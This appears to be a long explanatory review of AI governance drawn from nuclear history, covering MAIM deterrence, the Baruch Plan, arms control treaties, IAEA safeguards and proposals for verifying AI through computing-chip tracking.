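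Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive, and gave four conditions that together are enough to produce it: a fully defended point stops any attack there; the defender can cover every point with enough investment; the attacker can find gaps at some lower level of investment; and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile attacks on a ship probably fail the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles from each side produce two hits on average, and 100 from each side produce 20. To avoid this, the defender would need enough interceptors to block every path to the ship, and that many would get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive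 saturation more plausible for drone swarms, though far from certain.

The model matters for AI because software is easy to copy and run in quantity. Much of AI's effect in a conflict may be to let each side do more of what people could already do, such as finding software flaws or flying drones. If so, the question of whether AI favours the attacker has no fixed answer, because the same tool can help attackers in one year and defenders a few years later.

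Even a reliable measurement of the balance would not settle what it means for peace, and Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to say. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper on GovAI's website, presents a model in which states are best off when defence is very strong and worst off when attack has a middling advantage. In the middling case, they must arm heavily to deter each other, and any war is large. A very strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and cheaper. A technology that helps attackers could therefore make states better or worse off, depending on how strong attack already was.

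### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied nuclear deterrence directly to the building of AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

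Their argument starts with a country that tries to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the country loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals, for instance by locating all their missile submarines. Both outcomes threaten the rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

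Governments also have the means to stop the project. They can spy on it and use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training. If that fails, they can openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the datacentre would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this should expect sabotage and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, and that no treaty is needed to create it.

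| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat** | Destroying the attacker's country | Disabling a rival's AI project |
| **When it takes effect** | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What governments must be able to see** | That an attack has happened and who launched it | What a rival is building and how far it has got |
| **Why the threat is believable** | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody can fully protect an AI project, and sabotage may cost the saboteur little |

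MAIM improves on nuclear deterrence in one respect. Retaliating with nuclear weapons could be suicidal, which was Schelling's central problem, but corrupting a rival's training run is not. Of the attacks MAIM includes, only missile strikes raise that problem again.

But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while MAIM calls for action in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention closer precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. These are examples of prevention and may not have deterred anyone. Sabotage that looks like an ordinary software fault may slow a project down, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know it happened. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, yet they also value cyberattacks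 that leave few traces.

### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and colleagues count monitoring rival projects among the hard, open-ended problems of deterrence, but they are fairly confident that spying would work. They claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to see inside most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections, to prevent attacks on datacentres that only run consumer services. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about distinguishing civilian from military AI. They argue that the two are often functionally identical, so monitors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. In Jervis's terms, AI projects fall into the category where offence and defence look alike.

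It is also unclear how much progress would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a company could move by small steps from research in which AI assists people to research that runs with no human involvement, which is where Hendrycks and colleagues locate the danger. They propose that governments agree on a "ladder" of escalation, from spying up to missile strikes. They don't specify what a rival would have to do to provoke each kind of attack, and they list the definition of thresholds as another unsolved problem.

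*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers MAIM promising in some ways because mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. The main risk it identifies is military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and relying on that would be dangerously unstable. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives some reason to take this risk seriously, because heavy investment on both sides could eventually favour the network's defender.

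Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments should build datacentres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and develop better cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so stayed open to retaliation. The agreement not to fortify datacentres is in tension with another part of their strategy, which urges companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, because security that keeps out terrorists also hinders foreign intelligence services.

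Others have used deterrence theory to give nearly the opposite advice. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, considers how to avert attacks on AI projects, including by hardening and hiding the facilities. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggested rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Deterrence theory can evidently support deterring either an AI project or an attack on it, but does not establish which is safer.

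Dispersed computing would also weaken MAIM, because the threat works best against a few enormous datacentres. If developers could train a powerful model across many smaller sites, or with far fewer chips, a saboteur would have to find and hit more targets. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large-scale attack on many datacentres on the top rung of their escalation ladder, next to wider hostilities. They suggest that AI-run inspections could help if development becomes less centralised. They also suggest that governments could threaten a rival's other assets, which is ordinary coercion between great powers and carries the usual risks.

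*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that deterrence could do more than delay AI. This hardly conflicts with the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who did not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give governments time and a motive to agree on verification.

### Would a faster race be more stable?

Sarah Kreps, unlike Miles Brundage, sees merit in a fast and open race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI, because she thinks waiting is dangerous. She expects AGI to improve prediction and so reduce misunderstandings. If she is right, MAIM would prolong the period of guesswork that she fears, though she also thinks governments have tools for managing the risks in the meantime.

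Brundage argues against speed partly because of what he expects AI to do soon. He forecast that by 2027 it would be able to do most economically valuable computer work and would make cyberwarfare and biological weapons much easier. He also warned that a government might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. This is the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, with a new cause. If the fear was mistaken, a faster race would leave less time to discover that.

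The collection's editors thought that who was right would probably depend on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Kreps's argument requires a race that is both fast and transparent. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world has strong reasons to hide its progress, so Brundage's argument seems stronger on this point.

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether the winner would dominate. He argues that AGI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more about small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical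 weapons.

If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to race or to sabotage whoever is ahead. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. Europe's governments made a similar mistake in 1914, when they overestimated the advantage of attacking.

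## International control of atomic energy and arms control agreements

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, rather than leave it with rival states and rely on deterrence. The main nuclear agreements that governments later signed were more modest, letting the superpowers keep their weapons within limits. AI governance researchers have drawn on both approaches, sometimes in the same proposal.

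### The plan to own the atom

The physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt in July 1944 that the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race unless countries controlled it together, but he did not explain how. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report gave a detailed answer in March 1946. It came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in the department, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known physicist of the bomb project, and a few other consultants did most of the work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the report the most detailed American proposal of the period.

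Oppenheimer's group thought inspection alone would fail. An inspector who found a plant that could supply either power stations or bombs would have to guess what its owners intended. The group proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and run all uranium mining, refining and production of bomb material. Nobody else could then lawfully operate such a plant, so merely finding one would prove a violation.

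Countries would still run their own power stations, using fuel from the authority and subject to its inspection. The authority would research weapons as well as peaceful uses of atomic energy. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

To separate peaceful from military uses, the plan relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with another isotope so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could undo it. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped.

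President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Before presenting it, Baruch changed the plan to leave mining and refining to private companies, promise "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and remove the great powers' veto on atomic matters. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. His plan kept the veto and left penalties to each country's own laws.

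### Why it failed

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, but the United States would have handed over its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

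Inspection raised a similar difficulty. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe have argued that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this fully applied in 1946. American planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets there, and inspectors could have supplied the missing information.

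Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take such risks. From late 1945, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed less than four. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, has pointed out that the Soviet economy in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the whole American project, which should have made Groves's estimate look doubtful. Secrecy made such mistakes harder to catch. In January 1946, a military committee drew up a war plan that assumed it had 196 bombs, when there were about seven. Stalin had already committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors in.

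By mid-1946 the US and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, the negotiators admitted in May 1948 that they were deadlocked.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have prevented it. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto, for instance, was a mistake but probably made little difference, because the other countries could have gone to war with one that broke the treaty whatever the Security Council decided.

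Some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The United States did not go through with this, despite its monopoly on nuclear weapons. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its public was tired of war. Eliot's proposal is a close precedent for the attacks on AI projects that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss.

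### Limits between armed rivals

By the time Schelling and Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, the United States had well over 10,000 nuclear weapons. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. This definition covers informal restraint as well as treaties and does not require disarmament. They left open whether rivals should have fewer weapons, more weapons of certain kinds, or the same weapons in different places. For example, if missiles in submarines make a first strike pointless, an understanding that lets both sides build them can count as arms control.

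The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limited who could have nuclear weapons. The five countries that had already tested them could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency is far weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's group proposed, because the material it inspects belongs to the states. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

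The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let each superpower defend only two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment to check compliance, so neither had to admit inspectors, an issue that had troubled the Baruch talks. A nationwide defence would have needed large radars, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

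Wu's study came out three months after the treaty was signed, with a foreword recommending it as preparation for the next round of talks. She faulted the Americans of 1946 for relying too heavily on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. The 1972 negotiators had settled for a much smaller agreement that both sides could accept.

### Both approaches in Dafoe's agenda

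In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe listed four kinds of international institution that might prevent or end an AI race, from least to most powerful. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knew what counted as compliance. He thought this one feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger body, like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization, would also rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A still stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The most powerful was the "Atomic Development Authority" model, a global body outside the control of the great powers, with a monopoly on developing militarily important AI.

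Dafoe acknowledged this borrowing. He used the name from 1946, took his phrase about safety standards from the IAEA's statute, and asked what could be learned from the failure of the Baruch Plan and the success of the 1972 treaty. On the treaty, he cited Emanuel Adler's history of the experts who promoted it. He did not cite Schelling and Halperin in this part of the agenda, although all but the strongest of his institutions would leave the technology with states.

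He also suggested six conditions that make cooperation more likely. The talks of 1946 met hardly any of them:

| Condition | The Baruch talks | AI, in Dafoe's view in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides see large gains from an agreement** | No. Many American officials expected a long lead, and Stalin wanted his own bomb. | Possible, if governments come to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's existence |
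| **They trust each other** | Less and less, after disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran and the exposure of Soviet spies | Fairly good, between China and the West |
| **They agree on what compliance means** | No. Washington put control of materials first, and Moscow put disarmament first. | Worse than in other fields |
| **Compliance is easy to check** | No. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors. | Worse, though technical methods may help |
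| **Being cheated would do little harm** | No. The Soviet Union would have faced an armed United States until the last stage. | Worse, though technical methods may help |
| **There are few other reasons to cheat** | No. Washington relied on the bomb to offset larger Soviet armies. | Worse than in other fields |

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did much better. Its rules were fairly simple, satellites could check compliance, and a country that cheated would have needed years to gain much from it.

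### What researchers learned from nuclear history

Zaidi and Dafoe took up the agenda's question about the Baruch Plan. Their most encouraging finding is that such a radical proposal became official American policy. Fear of the bomb, the recent war and a campaign by scientists all helped, as did support from influential officials who cared mainly about national power. Some of these officials wanted to please the public, and some hoped to blame Moscow if the talks failed. They withdrew their support as soon as an agreement seemed to require sacrifices. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest case for international control just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for idealistic policies from officials who are about to leave office.

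They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about Washington in these years than about Moscow. They also list ways AI is different. Some make agreement easier, since today's great powers know more about each other and their economic systems are less opposed. Most make it harder, because private companies develop AI, it is already valuable across the economy, and rivals can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous AI project.

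One of the differences is a particular problem for limited agreements. Once a country is sure that it could retaliate after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little, so it can accept a ceiling on them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being worth having. Without such a point, a government might agree to a limit and soon regret it.

In *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) was more hopeful about modest measures. He concluded from nuclear history that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. He also warned that complex military systems are prone to accidents, so a promise to keep a human in control may offer little protection. Maas was writing about military AI, a narrower subject than the advanced AI that worried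 Dafoe.

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works. She found them by searching academic databases and the web for English-language texts that linked AI to terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", and by checking their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She sorted the works into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country.

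Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful, although critics often say the two are too different. The comparison supplies precise terms, and nuclear history provides warnings. Differences between the two technologies can help here, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Nuclear history also makes bold ideas respectable, because a researcher who proposes an international monopoly on computing power can point out that the United States once officially proposed something similar for uranium.

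This is a fair reply to the critics, but it makes the analogy very hard to discredit, because both its failures and its successes count in its favour. The selection of works has a similar effect, since it would have excluded any paper that dismissed the comparison without drawing lessons from it. Almost any history can supply warnings and bold ideas, so the case for using nuclear history in particular needs another basis. Many of the works Hatz reviewed point to the scale of the danger, and it is hard to think of a better precedent in that respect.

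### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA is one of the models researchers discuss most often. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar body for superintelligence. Hatz found that most scholars who analyse the idea also stress its limits.

The most serious objection is that IAEA inspectors deal with physical material, while AI is software that people can copy and change quickly. Supporters answer that an agency could track the specialised chips used to train AI, which are physical objects and come from a small number of suppliers. But Hatz writes that Sastry and colleagues, who made the case for controlling chips, recognised that comparing chips to uranium also has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. And once somebody has released a trained model, controls on chips may come too late.

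Critics also point out that private companies do most of the work in AI, that the technology may change faster than an international body can respond, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb three years later.

The history in Zaidi and Dafoe weakens another common objection, that no event has united governments in fear of AI as Hiroshima did with the atomic bomb. The US army expected the bomb to be useful against Soviet troops but not to transform warfare, and Stalin did not seem to fear it much. The IAEA did not open until twelve years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. The immediate shock produced the Baruch Plan, which failed, so shared fear was clearly not enough for an agreement, though it may be necessary.

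Many of these scholars would rather combine functions from several existing bodies than copy one. Others have adapted the NPT. Hatz describes an "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which only some countries would develop advanced AI, but they would share the benefits and accept rules on its use. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would also restrict the chips available to countries that did not join. Both proposals are open to an old complaint about the NPT, that it divides the world into privileged countries and the rest.

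### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) combines the two approaches. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

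The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. People could keep using existing AI.

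The draft by Scher and colleagues takes its ambition from the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy. It would forbid a whole class of dangerous activity to everyone, including the countries in the lead, by controlling a scarce physical input, in this case chips. It even mentions a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. But the chips would stay with their owners. The draft relies on national ownership under inspection, which Oppenheimer's group had rejected as too weak, with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

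Most of the proposed treaty's mechanisms are closer to later arms control. The United States and China would lead a governing council, export controls would keep chips away from countries outside the agreement, and governments would start with small confidence-building steps. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt its work. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that a treaty would authorise it.

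If the chips are left in place, a government that decided to break the agreement could start training quickly. It might need a decade or more if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve safe uses of AI and make the agreement easier to sign. In terms of Dafoe's conditions, they accept greater harm from being cheated in order to make agreement more attractive.

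They face another difficulty that the nuclear negotiators did not. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, but by one estimate the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The nearest nuclear parallel is again from 1946, in the proposal to give an international authority a monopoly on weapons research.

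Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. The new draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem because the United States would give up its lead in AI, which they count as one of the drawbacks. They think that lead is small, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Groves, by contrast, expected the American lead in atomic weapons to last twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe list rough equality in military power among the few circumstances that might have made a deal possible in 1946, so a narrow lead may make a deal easier now. However, trust between the United States and China looks lower than it did to Dafoe in 2018, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is yet worried enough to agree to a halt.

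## Verification: from nuclear safeguards to computing hardware

The draft treaty on superintelligence would need inspectors who could tell whether countries were complying. The IAEA has done similar work for decades, checking nuclear material through a system of accounts and inspections called safeguards. By June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

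### How safeguards work

A state declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also submits the design of each plant, including how material moves through it, and inspectors check that the plant matches the design. The operator keeps accounts of the material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg, it should end with 90 kg. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and measure the stock, and send samples to a laboratory. The difference between the books and the measured stock is called "material unaccounted for".

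Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, and at a large plant they can hide a theft. For example, a hypothetical plant that handles 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5% could be off by 25 kg even if nothing was stolen. Someone could stay within that margin by removing a little at a time, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls "protracted diversion". The glossary also lists cruder methods, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing real fuel with dummy fuel.

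Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and carried out 3,136 verifications in the field. It also bought 1,768 commercial satellite images and collected 600 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. The images and samples help inspectors find material that a state never declared, which is a harder problem. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an "additional protocol" that lets inspectors into more places, and 144 states had one in force by mid-2025.

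### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The agency sets how quickly inspectors should notice a loss by estimating how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if everything else was ready. The detection goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which allowed longer detection times for states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

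| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium** | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| **The same materials in used reactor fuel** | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

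By these figures, a well-prepared state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have its bomb parts weeks before the next one. The quantities are also disputed, and money and politics evidently help keep them unchanged. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget Moore already considers too small. A paper on the website of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats a proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

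Safeguards depend on inspectors having access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that by November inspectors had not seen this material for five months, although the agency aims to check it every month. They had returned to some undamaged sites but had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of checks that lets them vouch for where material is. The attacks ended inspections that were already taking place, which is an awkward precedent for Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope that the threat of sabotage will push governments towards inspections.

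### What a random sample can find

Inspectors can't check everything, so they take samples. Suppose that 5 sites out of 100 break the rules and inspectors visit 20 at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n, there are C(100, 20) possible sets of visits, and C(95, 20) of them include only honest sites. The chance of finding at least one violator is therefore

1 − C(95, 20)/C(100, 20) ≈ 68%

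In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA counted 90% as a "high" probability of detection and 20% as a "low" one. In this example, inspectors would need 37 visits to reach 90% and five to pass 20%. If only one site were cheating, they would need 90 visits to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation at a site they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching anyone with 20 visits drops from 68% to 41%. This is a minor problem with plutonium, which instruments can identify, but a serious one with AI.

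### Inspectors and spies

More inspections would catch more cheating, but a government may have good reason to refuse them because inspectors may learn military secrets, as the Soviet Union had reason to fear in 1946. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this risk the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another offers it a reward for not doing so. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal if

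(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state could offer, G is what the cheating state would gain by being armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

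With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, the expected gain from cheating is 5. If satellites and spies give a τ of 0.3, the expected loss is only 3.7, so the deal fails. Inspectors who raise τ to 0.8 increase the loss to 8.2, which is enough to deter the first state from cheating. But the same inspectors may discover weaknesses that tempt the second state to attack, and then the first state would be foolish to admit them. Sometimes no level of inspection is thorough enough to deter cheating and still safe enough for the inspected state to accept.

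Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three settings. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, while France insisted on them. The naval agreements of that period did better because they limited large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

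Earlier scholars put more of the blame for blocked treaties on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty only because neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. Their theory may also help explain why nuclear safeguards spread so widely, since most of the plants the IAEA visits are civilian and hold few military secrets. Datacentres that mix civilian and military work are harder to inspect without exposing such secrets.

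### Chips in place of uranium

Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips come from very few suppliers and are easy to count, large collections of them are detectable, and a government can deny them to particular users. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Uranium shares most of these properties, and Hatz describes control of the chip supply as the counterpart of control over fissile material.

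Yonadav Shavit proposed the most detailed scheme, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep records of the training run that produced the model, and an inspector could later repeat parts of the run to check whether the records matched the snapshot. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

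| Nuclear practice | Counterpart for chips | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaring material and plants** | A register of advanced chips, and reports to governments on large training runs | Sastry and colleagues |
| **Accounting for material** | Tracking chips from the factory to their owners | Shavit; Sastry and colleagues |
| **Seals and cameras** | Snapshots that the chip records between inspections | Shavit |
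| **Checking samples against the books** | Repeating parts of a training run to test the developer's records | Shavit |
| **Locks that need more than one person's consent** | Chips that run the riskiest training only if several parties agree | Sastry and colleagues |

Random sampling suits this scheme well because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, so inspectors don't need to examine many to find it. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random check of 50 would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of those 1,000. But this works only if the snapshots are reliable and the inspectors know about all 10,000 chips.

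Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the clearest case of borrowing, because it studies nuclear verification in order to apply the results to AI. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI could be about as hard as problems nuclear negotiators had already managed. The preparation is considerable. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information. Governments would have to set up a partial system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later wanted to. The IAEA similarly started with limited rights and gained access to more places decades later.

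### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can use radiation to distinguish things that look the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, two Soviet missiles that were identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Chips give off no such signal, so a chip working on a forbidden model looks like one working on a permitted model. Researchers have methods for examining a model's inner workings directly, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

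Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run while it was under way, because a finished model is so easy to copy. By that standard, inspectors would need to check Shavit's snapshots frequently, since records read a year later would prove the violation too late to prevent it.

The IAEA has kept the same significant quantity for highly enriched uranium since 1980. Scher and colleagues recognised, however, that better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit on computing power out of date. Developers can also improve some models by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question, without any new training run for inspectors to find.

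Daley, chief AI officer at a Canadian university, thinks these difficulties could make each other worse. In his example, the US and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. A government that feared spying would release less data. Its rival would then be less certain and demand more access, which would make the spying problem worse. Better technology might not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring. Even a series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

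His main remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks to reveal evidence of compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected side confirm this. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. As of 2026, AI verification has promising components but no working system. Nuclear verification is also in poor shape. Besides the trouble in Iran, New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

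### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have started to admit outside evaluators even though no treaty requires it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to bring in independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact passages in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much.

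This was a large change. As recently as June, METR (2026) disclosed that it had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have the new freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest still need permission to publish.

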